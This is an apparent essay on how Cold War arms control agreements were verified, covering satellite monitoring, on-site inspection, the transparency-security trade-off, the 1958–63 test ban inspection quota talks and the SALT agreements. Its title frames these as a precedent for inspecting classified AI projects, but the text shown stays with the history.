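# From Satellites to Inspectors: How Cold War Arms Control Opened Secret Sites, and What That Suggests for Classified AI Projects

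## How states check arms agreements, and why secrecy gets in the way

In arms control, rival states agree to limit, cut or give up particular weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating limits on their nuclear forces in the late 1960s. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, count five such agreements before the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and three more between the United States and Russia from 1993 to 2010.

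Cold War arms agreements were hard to check because a government that gives up missiles wants to know that its rival has done the same, but the rival treats the places where it builds and keeps missiles as state secrets. Until the mid-1980s the Soviet Union refused almost all foreign inspection of such places, so the two sides could limit only what each could observe from outside the other's borders. Between 1986 and 1991 it accepted inspectors at exercises, test sites, missile bases and a missile plant. That change and its later reversal are an imperfect precedent for judging whether a state would let foreign inspectors into an AI project that it protects as a national security secret.

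### Collecting evidence and judging it

Monitoring means collecting evidence about what another state is doing. Verification means judging from that evidence whether the state is keeping an agreement. Different people do these two tasks, and the tasks fail in different ways, though people usually don't distinguish them in everyday speech.

Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, divides verification into five parts. Treaty language defines what counts as compliance. Monitoring systems gather data. Analysts sort the data and compare sources to build a picture of the other side's forces, which is usually incomplete. Political leaders evaluate that picture against the treaty and, if they think they see a violation, must decide how to resolve it. Woolf describes the evaluation as essentially political, because the treaty text may be vague and the evidence almost always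 leaves some doubt.

Podvig and Woolf point out that the arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union created no independent body to collect data, settle disputes or punish violations. Each government judged for itself whether the other was complying and took its complaints to a joint commission, where the two sides could exchange technical explanations.

The United States' working standard was to detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond to it, and no one expected to catch every violation. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser and negotiator under President Reagan, told the Senate in 1988 that the new treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave him "high confidence, not perfect confidence" of meeting that standard. Under such a standard, a state needs to look more closely when the other side could do more harm before anyone noticed.

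### What sensors outside the border can show

National technical means are a state's own remote sensors, which it uses to check a treaty without entering the other state's territory. Woolf notes that both superpowers would have run these systems even without treaties, because they supply basic intelligence.

Photographic satellites are good for monitoring large things that stand in the open or take a long time to build, such as missile silos, bombers on an airfield or a shipyard at work. Skilled analysts can also identify some weapons that are hidden from view, as Americans did when they learned to recognise Soviet missiles and bombers by the crates used to ship them by sea. But photographs can't show what is inside a building, or whether a missile's nose cone covers one warhead or ten. Missiles on trucks are even harder to monitor, because crews can move them at night.

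Radars on land and on ships track a missile's path and speed during a test flight. States can also intercept telemetry, the data a missile radios to its makers during a test, which adds measurements from inside the missile. Analysts can combine the two to work out the missile's throw-weight (the load it can carry), which limits the warheads it could deliver. Both methods work only when a missile is flown, and neither shows what a particular missile in a silo is carrying. The state testing the missile can also encrypt its telemetry so that others can't read it.

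Analysts use the ground vibrations that seismometers record to locate an underground nuclear explosion and estimate its size. Satellites with light sensors can detect the double flash of a test above ground. Monitoring is weakest for small underground events. In early 1963, seismology could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Similar doubts arose after the Cold War, in August 1997, when some observers took a tremor near Russia's Arctic test site for a secret explosion. Data from several stations later placed it offshore and pointed to an earthquake.

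No sensor records intent. A photograph of an idle missile factory looks the same whether or not its director has orders to restart production next month.

On-site inspection, which means a visit or continuous presence by foreign inspectors at a place agreed in a treaty, fills some of these gaps. Unlike satellites, it exists only because a treaty allows it. It comes in several forms:

- In a baseline inspection, inspectors make a first visit to check the inventory that a state has declared.
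- In a short-notice inspection, they go to a listed site that they have named only hours before.
- In a challenge inspection, they follow up a specific suspicion, sometimes at a place the state never declared.
- In portal monitoring, they live beside a factory and check what leaves its gates.
- In an elimination inspection, they watch the other side destroy the weapons it has promised to give up.

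An inspector who comes to count missiles will also notice the guards, the radios, the state of the roads and the other equipment on the base. Arms controllers use the term "collateral information" for anything an inspector learns beyond what the treaty requires. Woolf similarly distinguishes the facts needed to verify a treaty from the broader set an intelligence service would like to have. This causes trouble because the government verifying the treaty also wants the intelligence.

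### The trade-off between transparency and security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman develop a theory of this problem. States spent about 2.2% of world output on arms in 2016, and two rivals could keep the same balance of power for less money by agreeing to arm less. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will secretly cheat. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state can dispel the fear by allowing inspections. They therefore ask what stops states from allowing them.

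Their model has an arming state, which may build a new weapon, and a monitoring state, which wants to prevent that. In each period the arming state can secretly invest in the weapon at a cost *k*, and the investment succeeds with probability λ. If it has not succeeded yet, the monitoring state detects the attempt with probability τ. Without a deal the arming state invests, and its rival either puts up with this or answers with an arms race or a war, all of which waste resources. A deal saves that waste. Call the saving *S*: it is the most that the monitoring state can hand over as a reward for good behaviour. The arming state has no reason to cheat in secret so long as

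δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

δ, a number below one, is the weight that both sides put on the next period compared with this one, and *G* is how much better the arming state would do with the new weapon than if it were caught and punished. The right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating. The left-hand side is the reward that a cheat can expect to lose, either because the rival detects the effort or because the weapon's appearance reveals it. Better detection raises the left-hand side, so monitoring must reach some minimum level before complying is better than cheating. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. The requirement is higher when the weapon would greatly shift the balance of power, or when a state could build it quickly.

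If the monitoring state's own satellites and spies can gather the minimum information needed to check compliance, the two states can make what the theory calls a closed deal, with no inspectors. If that isn't enough, the arming state has to allow inspectors in. But access also reveals the arming state's weak points, which raises what the monitoring state could gain from a war or an arms race. Past a certain level of access, the monitoring state would rather use that knowledge than keep its promise. The arming state expects this and will refuse to go past that level. This security requirement limits access, so an agreement with inspectors is possible only if they can get the minimum information within that limit.

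Agreement therefore fails when both remote sensors are not good enough and the extra access needed would expose more than the host can safely show. Fear of cheating alone does not prevent agreement. In the model, if inspections revealed only whether the host was complying, some deal would always be available, however tempting the weapon.

Verifying an agreement takes more inspection when the weapon is small, quick to make, spread over many sites or similar to civilian goods. A state can safely allow less inspection when it keeps other secrets in the same place. Coe and Vaynman compare two possible bans. A ban on producing the nuclear explosive material for bombs would send inspectors to a few large plants that work slowly and are hard to disguise. A ban on turning existing material into bombs would send them to many military bases to look for a small activity that can pass for conventional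 explosives testing. A state also has less to lose from inspections if its press and private firms already reveal a good deal than if the army owns the sites and the government controls the news.

Their best historical evidence is on Iraq. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing inspectors, almost always at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his Special Security Organisation. That organisation had hidden the weapons programmes, and it also guarded Saddam's life at a time when the CIA was encouraging coups against him. Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing whether the latest inspection request would endanger the regime. Washington mostly took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons.

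Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspectors, because a battleship takes years to build in plain view. They failed to limit air and land forces, which would have needed inspection. Britain resisted inspection partly because it would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

The Cold War evidence is better for the American side than for the Soviet side. A 1951 CIA report describes the trade-off in nearly the same terms as the theory, but Coe and Vaynman concede that internal Soviet discussions are harder to find. They also estimate that the arms races in their three settings make up almost 40% of all military spending over two centuries, though this doesn't show how much of the arming the trade-off caused. Three selected settings can show that the mechanism is real, but not how often it decides the outcome.

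Other accounts put more emphasis on politics. Podvig and Woolf hold that relations between Washington and Moscow improved first, and that the big treaties of 1987 and 1991 were a result. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), as New Books Network summarises it, argues that domestic upheaval such as a change of leader can make arms control possible. Both claims are consistent with the trade-off, but they imply that the limit on access depends partly on what leaders believe, so it can change even when the hardware does not. Leaders have less reason to keep a secret from a rival who seems unlikely to attack, and a new leader may doubt generals who say that a secret is vital.

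Coe and Vaynman list some things that should ease the problem. Better sensors can make inspectors unnecessary. A third party that both sides trust could inspect and report only whether the state complies. The CIA's penetration of the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq shows how fragile such trust can be.

### Missile silos and fermenters

Vaynman and a second colleague, Tristan Volpe, attribute the severity of the trade-off for a given technology to two variables. The first is distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell a forbidden military use from a permitted civilian one. When it is low, inspectors must look more closely. The second is integration, which is how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. When it is high, inspectors will see more that they have no need to see.

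A fixed missile silo does well on both counts because it is large, stays in place, and has no civilian purpose. In the early 1960s, however, Soviet military missiles were hard to tell apart from space rockets because both used the same boosters and launch sites. When the United States proposed a missile freeze in 1964, it asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles sat in hardened silos while the space rockets still flew from well-known launch centres, and American negotiators stopped asking for inspections. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this change to the physical separation of missiles and space rockets. Coe and Vaynman, looking at the same two negotiations, attribute it to better satellites. Both developments happened in the same years, so this episode can't show which mattered more.

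Daley illustrates Vaynman and Volpe's point with the fermenter, the tank in which a factory grows microbes. It presents both problems, because it may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may hold valuable commercial processes unrelated to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of verification. Daley does not attribute this to fermenters alone, since the talks on adding such a system also broke down over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls.

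Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 weapons technologies in this way. They found five cases and only one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, in what they call the dead zone, where military use is hard to distinguish from civilian use and integration is high. States did better in the mixed cases. Nuclear technology is hard to distinguish, since the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but it is separate from most of the economy, and states have accepted intrusive inspection of it. Warships and aircraft are easy to recognise but widely used, so states have relied on their own intelligence or on tightly restricted visits. The easy category, where military use is easy to distinguish and integration is low, contains only two cases, long-range rockets after 1970 and early space technology. This is thin support for a general rule, and Vaynman and Volpe say that technology constrains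 agreements without determining them.

### Agreements from 1963 to 2010

The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive checks. By May 1991, the foreword to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* could describe cooperative monitoring, including on-site inspection, as a regular feature of arms control.

| Signed | Agreement | Subject | How states checked it |
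|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | National technical means |
| 1968 | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Spread of nuclear weapons | International inspection of civil nuclear sites in states without nuclear weapons |
| 1972 | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and SALT Interim Agreement | Missile defences; long-range missile launchers | National technical means |
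| 1972 | Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons | No inspection system |
| 1974 | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Underground tests above 150 kilotons | Seismometers; on-site measurement under a 1990 protocol |
| 1979 | SALT II (never in force) | Long-range missiles and bombers | National technical means |
| 1986 | Stockholm Document | Military exercises in Europe | Advance notice, observers, on-site inspection |
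| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | National technical means, data exchange, on-site inspection, portal monitoring |
| 1990 | Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | Tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and similar arms | National technical means, data exchange, inspection within limits of time and place |
| 1991 | START I | Long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | National technical means, data and telemetry exchange, on-site inspection, portal monitoring |
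| 1993 | Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical weapons | Routine and challenge inspection by an international body |
| 1993 | START II (never in force) | Land-based missiles with several warheads | START I's system with added inspections |
| 2002 | Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty | Deployed long-range warheads | No system of its own; START I's until December 2009 |
| 2010 | New START | Deployed long-range warheads, missiles and bombers | National technical means, data exchange, on-site inspection, some telemetry |

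## The nuclear test ban talks, 1958 to 1963: three inspections or seven

### Why Moscow refused inspectors

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about inspection from their first talks on nuclear disarmament. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, speaking for the United States at the United Nations, proposed an international authority to control atomic energy everywhere. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, and under Baruch's plan it would give up control of its own programme in stages, as the authority's controls began to work. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban the bombs and then discuss how to check the ban.

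*The politics of verification*, a mid-1980s chapter from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, accepts that each side believed its own argument. American officials saw disarmament promises without inspection as empty, and Soviet officials saw inspection without disarmament as spying. During the test ban talks, the Soviet ambassador Semyon Tsarapkin compared the dispute to a quarrel over mothballs for a bearskin while the bear was still alive in the woods.

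President Eisenhower's 1955 Open Skies proposal gave the Soviet side a stronger reason to worry about spying. It would have let each country's reconnaissance aircraft fly freely over the other and required the two to exchange blueprints of their military establishments. American records that SIPRI cites show that officials feared a surprise attack and wanted warning of one. They also show that the United States already had the weapons to strike Soviet nuclear forces first and mainly lacked accurate information about where to aim them, which reconnaissance flights would have supplied. Soviet secrecy therefore offset some of the American superiority, because an attacker can't be sure of destroying weapons it hasn't found.

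Khrushchev later gave much the same explanation in his memoirs, where he wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position" (quoted in Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). Suspicious Westerners believed that a government that refused inspectors meant to cheat.

The American archives offer more support for the Soviet fear of spying than for the suspicion that the Soviets were cheating. Burr and Montford show that Eisenhower valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into Soviet society. The documents also show that American officials did not know whether the Soviets were cheating. In April 1961 the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, told Kennedy's advisers that detecting a small Soviet test would be a matter of luck, and a scientific panel that summer could not say whether the Soviets were testing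 in secret.

The evidence from the Soviet side is thinner, since Khrushchev's remark comes from a memoir and not from a record of Soviet leaders making the decision. Weakness also doesn't rule out cheating, because a state that is behind may have more to gain from secret tests. Shearer (1985), in *On-Site Inspection for Arms Control*, suggests a motive that requires neither weakness nor a plan to cheat, which is that reciprocal inspection offered Soviet officials little because they could already follow American programmes through congressional hearings and the press.

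### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

By 1958 public fear of radioactive fallout had made a ban on nuclear tests a serious possibility. The Soviet Union stopped testing in March, and that summer scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how governments could check compliance with a ban.

Underground tests were the hardest to verify because they could be mistaken for earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so seismometers on all sides should first register a push away from the blast. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so some seismometers first register a push and others a pull. But the signal from a small event thousands of kilometres away is faint, and the ordinary trembling of the ground can hide that first movement. Small earthquakes are also much more common than large ones, so detecting smaller explosions means ruling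 out many more earthquakes.

The Geneva experts proposed 170 control posts in and around Eurasia and North America, using seismometers, air sampling, and acoustic and electromagnetic sensors. They concluded that this network could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the energy of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or how the international body would decide that a suspicious event needed an inspection. Eisenhower still found their report encouraging enough to offer a one-year halt in testing. Treaty talks opened in Geneva on 31 October.

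Within weeks, American data seemed to undermine the report. Air Force analysts studied a series of underground nuclear tests in Nevada and concluded that the experts had underestimated both how hard it was to tell earthquakes from explosions and how many Soviet earthquakes were the size of a small test. The Soviet delegation called the new data a diversion. Soviet scientists were right to challenge the earthquake count, which Burr and Montford describe as too high by a significant factor. But the Air Force's work was so highly classified that nobody found the mistake for several years.

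By mid-1959 American physicists had also worked out how a country could cheat on a test ban. A bomb buried in tightly packed rock crushes the rock around it and sends out strong seismic waves. If it goes off inside a large enough cavity, the gas spreads the pressure over the walls, which give a little and spring back, so much less of the energy leaves as seismic waves. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, calculated that this could weaken the signal by a factor of 200, making a 100-kiloton test look like a half-kiloton one.

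In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, briefed him on both problems. Kistiakowsky used the mistaken earthquake count, as Burr and Montford point out, and said inspectors would have to examine about 1,715 events a year to have a real chance of identifying one of a series of tests below five kilotons. Muffling made detection even more doubtful. Eisenhower concluded that underground tests appeared impossible to control.

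Latter's theory survived expert scrutiny, but the engineering was daunting. A panel under the physicist Robert Bacher estimated in 1959 that hiding just 10 kilotons would need a hole of about a million cubic metres, equivalent to a cube 100 metres on each side. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, March 2*, a State Department record from 1961, Kennedy's science adviser Jerome Wiesner said that a country that had never tried the method would have to proceed very slowly and cautiously. Opponents of a ban could argue that hiding a test was possible in theory, and supporters could respond that it would be very hard to do.

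### From twenty inspections to seven

Because instruments would leave some events unexplained, the two sides discussed sending inspectors to a sample of them. The Soviet Union at first wanted a veto over each visit. In May 1959 Khrushchev suggested a fixed yearly quota instead, arguing that the mere possibility of a visit would deter cheating.

| Date | Western figure for inspections a year in the Soviet Union | Soviet figure |
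|---|---|---|
| Mid-1959 | 100, in internal American discussion | "No large number" |
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| May 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3, withdrawn in November |
| November 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 3 |

The American negotiator Arthur Dean explained the middle figures in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean, 1963). He said Washington wanted one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists claimed that their country had no more than 60 such events a year, which gave 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were more, and Washington set a ceiling of 20. Better instruments and research then let Dean go down to eight or ten.

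In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev accepted two or three inspections a year. He believed Dean had told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that Washington might settle for two to four. Kennedy insisted in his reply, *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), that the only numbers Dean had mentioned were eight to ten. Kuznetsov later told the Geneva conference that Dean had offered three.

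Dean denied this. He recalled answering "emphatically no" when Kuznetsov asked about two or three inspections, but adding that Moscow would find the Americans reasonable once it accepted obligatory inspection. At their next meeting, Kuznetsov reminded Dean that he had spoken of a "small" number. That word may explain the confusion. But Dean was defending himself more than three months after the conversations, and Kuznetsov's version was quite different.

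Kennedy and Khrushchev each thought he had already made the large concession and was waiting for the other to match it. In the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Conversation*, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, recalls that Khrushchev couldn't understand why the Americans refused two or three inspections, while they couldn't understand why he wouldn't go up to seven.

The two sides also differed over the terms of inspection. Moscow had spoken of "invitational" inspections, and Dean could not tell from the Soviet text whether inspectors would have a right to go. He also argued that three visits would amount to only one in practice, because Washington would never dare to use the last, and using the first would start a quarrel about the others. Khrushchev wanted to limit visits to earthquake zones. Kennedy objected that unexplained tremors were most suspicious where earthquakes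 were rare, though he accepted that such a tremor might occur near a secret defence site and offered safeguards against spying on the way there.

The two sides also argued again about what to settle first. Kennedy and Macmillan (1963) told Khrushchev in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* that Moscow wanted to agree on the number of inspections before the procedures, while the West wanted the reverse. But Wiesner complained in *Memorandum from Wiesner to Fisher, February 12* that the United States had no clear position on many of the procedures.

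### Seismic stations without staff

A sealed, automatic seismometer seemed to offer a way around the problem because it could record only ground motion. Scientists from both blocs discussed such "black boxes" in London in September 1962 at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of unofficial East–West meetings. Later that month, in *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), Khrushchev called the idea "mechanical control without men" and offered to accept two or three of the boxes on Soviet territory. He credited the idea to British scientists, while Kennedy had heard it was Soviet.

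The stations could add to the evidence but not replace a visit. Kennedy complained that the three sites Moscow had suggested lay outside the areas with the most earthquakes. Stations there would detect more events but do little to identify them. He wanted stations around Kamchatka in the far east and Tashkent in Central Asia. He also wanted American or international observers to check the instruments from time to time, so even the stations would have required outside visits. Khrushchev agreed in January 1963 to move two of the stations.

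Ten private meetings that month produced some useful detail, including a Soviet list of 73 existing seismic stations and figures for background noise at the proposed sites. The Soviet government broke off the meetings on 31 January. According to an American assessment in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, this was a bargaining tactic and Moscow still wanted a treaty.

Later in 1963, Wiesner told Kennedy in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)* that the automatic stations would add little, and that Washington could accept the Soviet figure of three stations or drop the stations altogether. To get around the deadlock over inspections, he proposed 15 over five years for the whole country and another 10 for the Kuril Islands alone, with no more than four of the first group and three of the second in any one year. Khrushchev would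 keep his average of three a year for the Soviet Union as a whole, and Washington could make up to seven visits in a single year. About 38% of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kurils and 35% in Kamchatka, both remote places with few military secrets.

This was a practical response to the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, because it put the extra inspections where they would reveal the least. Negotiators never found out whether it would work, because by the summer both governments had turned to a smaller treaty.

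### A ban on the tests that sensors could detect

Washington suggested in 1959 that the powers ban tests in the atmosphere and leave underground ones for later, but Moscow refused. Khrushchev was still objecting in September 1962, when he warned Kennedy that such a treaty would create an illusion, because both sides would go on improving their weapons underground. He would accept it only if underground tests also stopped while talks continued, and he offered a five-year halt. Kennedy did not want a long halt that nobody could police.

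Khrushchev dropped the condition in 1963. Relations had improved after Kennedy's conciliatory speech at American University in June, and Khrushchev may also have wanted to isolate China, which was close to its first test and opposed the talks. Negotiators in Moscow finished the text in July, and the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It needed no inspectors because both sides already agreed that their own instruments were good enough to detect tests there.

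The treaty ended fallout from American, British and Soviet atmospheric tests, but Khrushchev was right in his warning about the arms race. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped both superpowers develop new weapons by making underground testing routine. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had supported it only on conditions that included continued testing and better monitoring. Washington and Moscow did not agree to limit the size of underground tests until 1974.

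### Who decides what is adequate?

In *The Politics of Verification*, a 1999 history of American test ban policy, Gallagher argues that assumptions about verification shaped the domestic debate in ways that hindered agreement. As Daley summarises her case, instruments set limits on what a state can detect, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

A simple calculation shows why scientific evidence could not settle the choice between three inspections and seven. Suppose 50 events a year remain unidentified, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors pick sites at random and always recognise a test when they visit one. Three inspections would catch at least one of the tests about 28% of the time, and seven would catch at least one about 55% of the time. Real inspectors would choose sites better than at random, but they might also find nothing at the right place. Better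 data would improve these estimates but would not show whether a 28% risk of exposure is enough to deter a government.

American officials used different standards. In 1959 Secretary of State Christian Herter's side argued that a reasonable level of deterrence would be enough, while conservative Republican senators wanted an ironclad system. In February 1963 William Foster, who ran the American arms control agency, told the CIA's director, John McCone, that six inspections would be acceptable, although official policy was still ten. McCone's note of the conversation, *Memorandum for the File* (Office of the Historian, 1963), also gives Foster's estimate of 40 or 50 unidentified events a year, of which intelligence might explain as many as half. If it explained half, Washington's one-in-five rule would have required only four or five inspections. The demand for seven was based at least as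 much on what officials thought they could accept and defend at home as on the seismology.

But the technical limits were real. Chayes (2021), in *Arms Control and Verification*, attributes the lack of a full ban to inadequate detection technology as well as Soviet resistance to inspection, and Shearer attributes it largely to the difficulty of telling small explosions from earthquakes. Foster told McCone that the proposed system could miss explosions of up to one kiloton in granite and ten to twenty in tuff, a soft volcanic rock. His staff thought that Moscow could get away with one test or perhaps a few, but not with a meaningful series. A few tests might have achieved little, since American weapon designers expected to need six or eight to turn one new device into a weapon of even limited use.

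Gallagher's argument therefore explains the dispute over the quota better than it explains the treaty. Sensors could detect large explosions in the air, so nobody had to bargain over how much uncertainty to accept about them. When relations improved in 1963, the two governments banned all but underground tests instead of compromising on those. It is also unclear whether a more relaxed American standard would have produced a full ban. Wiesner saw no sign that Moscow would accept even five or six inspections, and he was not sure it wanted a ban at all.

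## The SALT agreements, 1972 and 1979: limiting what satellites and radio interception could count

In November 1969, American and Soviet delegations met in Helsinki to begin the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) on the missiles and bombers that could carry nuclear weapons from one country to the other. The talks led to two agreements in May 1972, known together as SALT I, and to the SALT II treaty in June 1979. None of these agreements provided for inspectors in either country. As in 1963, negotiators set limits that each side could check with its own sensors, but this time they also gave the sensors legal protection.

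### How spy satellites became legal

On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over the Urals. That August, an American satellite returned its first photographs of Soviet territory. The plane had clearly violated Soviet airspace, but it was unclear whether the satellite had, because states had never agreed how high airspace reached. In 1962 Moscow asked the United Nations to declare that collecting intelligence by satellite was incompatible with the peaceful use of space.

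Moscow dropped the demand the following year. It had begun flying its own photographic satellites in 1962, so a ban would now have deprived it of intelligence too. Protesting was also of little use, because Moscow could not keep a satellite out by refusing permission, as it could an inspector.

By 1969 satellites had changed what American officials thought they could negotiate. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, from that year, describes American verification capability as a "major new factor". One official asked whether the capability could be neutralised, and the CIA's director, Richard Helms, replied, "Sure, very easily." A treaty that depended on sensors would therefore also depend on the other side not interfering with them.

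### What the 1972 agreements protected

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, later reduced to one, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Article XII of the ABM Treaty (Federation of American Scientists' copy) has three paragraphs on verification, which Article V of the Interim Agreement repeats.

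The first paragraph required each side to use its national technical means "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law", which allowed a satellite in orbit but not a spy plane in the other side's airspace. The second prohibited interference with those means, such as blinding or jamming a satellite. The third prohibited "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification", such as putting a camouflage net over a new silo to keep it out of the count.

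The ban on concealment applied only to deliberate measures that made it harder to check a treaty limit, and it did not require either government to show the other anything. The Interim Agreement, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, also let both sides continue their current practices for building, assembling, converting or overhauling weapons, so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could continue to do so.

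Neither agreement defined national technical means or mentioned satellites, though both governments had a legal duty not to interfere with each other's satellites. Washington still treated the existence of its satellite reconnaissance as secret in 1972, partly because officials thought that discussing it in public would upset Moscow. Neither government would officially describe its satellites for the next six years, until President Carter openly acknowledged the American photographic satellites in October 1978.

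The Soviet Union gave up little by accepting this clause. American satellites were already overhead, the clause protected Soviet satellites too, and accepting it removed one argument for inspectors. The United States gained more because it had fewer other ways to learn about its rival's forces.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

A government that has questions about a photograph may not be able to answer them by taking more photographs. Article XIII of the ABM Treaty set up a Standing Consultative Commission where the two governments could ask each other about suspicious activity, volunteer information and agree on how to dismantle weapons. It was the joint commission for SALT, and each side had a commissioner, a deputy, an executive secretary and as many advisers as it liked.

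Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner on the Standing Consultative Commission, described its work in a secret hearing that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee later published as *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). The Commission was then in its sixteenth session. Sessions usually opened with an exchange of notifications that the Commission's procedures required. It had completed detailed rules for destroying or dismantling surplus launchers and missile defences in July 1974, and had carried out the ABM Treaty's five-year review in 1977.

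The Commission's regulations kept its proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Buchheim thought this had made the discussions more candid, though he conceded that it went against the American preference for openness. Congressional committees, but not the public, received reports on what the Commission agreed.

Two early disputes show how it worked. In 1973 American satellites photographed new silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile bases, which would have broken the freeze if they were for missiles. Soviet officials explained in the Commission that the silos were launch-control posts, and American analysts later reached the same conclusion from their own evidence. The Soviets also complained about the shelters that American crews put over Minuteman missile silos while working on them. The United States said the shelters kept out the weather, but eventually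 made them smaller. SALT II then banned silo shelters that impeded verification.

According to an official American summary printed with the ABM Treaty, in every case the United States raised, either the Soviet activity stopped or further information resolved the concern. That may be fair for the 1970s, but it does not fit the later dispute over a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, and the summary is one government's account of its own diplomacy. Thomas Halsted, who was a spokesman for the American arms control agency under Carter, describes the Commission's decline in the 1980s in *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, a newspaper article from early 1988. He says Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger ordered the American commissioner to use the meetings only to accuse the Soviets. Halsted was a critic of the Reagan administration, whose officials would have said that the Soviets had given them plenty to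 complain about. Either way, the Commission could settle a question only while both governments wanted an answer.

### Counting silos and submarine tubes

The Interim Agreement limited launchers, the silos and submarine tubes from which missiles are fired, but not the missiles themselves or the warheads on them. The Congressional Research Service (1982) attributes this partly to what the two sides could monitor, and says verification requirements had become "key determinants" of what agreements contained.

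Satellites could count silos, but not missiles in storage or warheads under a nose cone, so a limit on launchers left two gaps. A state could store extra missiles beside its silos and reload after firing. SALT II later tried to prevent this by banning rapid-reload systems and surplus missiles at launch sites. A state could also put more warheads on each missile. If it replaced single-warhead missiles in 100 silos with three-warhead missiles, it would have 300 warheads instead of 100, but the launcher count would stay at 100.

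Monitoring was only part of the reason for the second gap. American officials also had a strategic reason to favour a limit on launchers, which satellites could check. The White House talking points in *Special SALT BriefNotes May 1972* (1972) admit that the United States had no offensive programme under way except MIRVs, the separately aimed warheads that allow one missile to attack several targets. The country had no plans for more land-based missiles, and its next submarine missile was years off. A freeze on launchers thus stopped the Soviet Union where it was building fastest, without restricting MIRVs, where the United States was ahead.

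### The failed MIRV ban of 1970

A MIRV missile carries its warheads on a small manoeuvring stage, called a bus, which turns and releases them one at a time towards different targets. The United States first tested MIRVs in 1968 and began deploying them in June 1970. The Soviet Union had not yet tested any. According to White House talking points from May 1972, it still had only a simpler design whose warheads all fall around one target.

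American agencies disagreed about a MIRV ban. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* shows that in 1969 the State Department and the arms control agency wanted a comprehensive proposal, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Pentagon's international office preferred limited ones. In March 1970, Ronald Spiers of the State Department argued that a MIRV ban with very low levels of missile defence would serve American security best. In the memorandum *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, he asked only that the delegation keep the option open and find out what Moscow thought, without seeking an immediate decision.

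At the Vienna round that began in April, the American delegation proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, with on-site inspection. The Soviet delegation proposed a ban on producing and deploying them, without inspection. Each proposal favoured the side that made it. The American ban would have let the United States keep what it had learned from its tests while preventing the Soviet Union from running any. The Soviet ban would have let Soviet engineers go on testing until they caught up, and nobody could have checked whether American factories had stopped production.

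On 20 May 1970 the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, asked for new instructions so that he could explore Soviet reactions to changes in the American position, according to source notes in the Office of the Historian's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*. By August Washington had made a new proposal that did not include a MIRV ban.

The argument that inspection was the real obstacle rests on the limits of remote sensors. Once a state has tested MIRVs, satellites can't show which of its missiles carry them or what its factories are producing. According to the 1972 talking points, production was essentially unverifiable without inspectors, and Moscow was to blame for refusing them.

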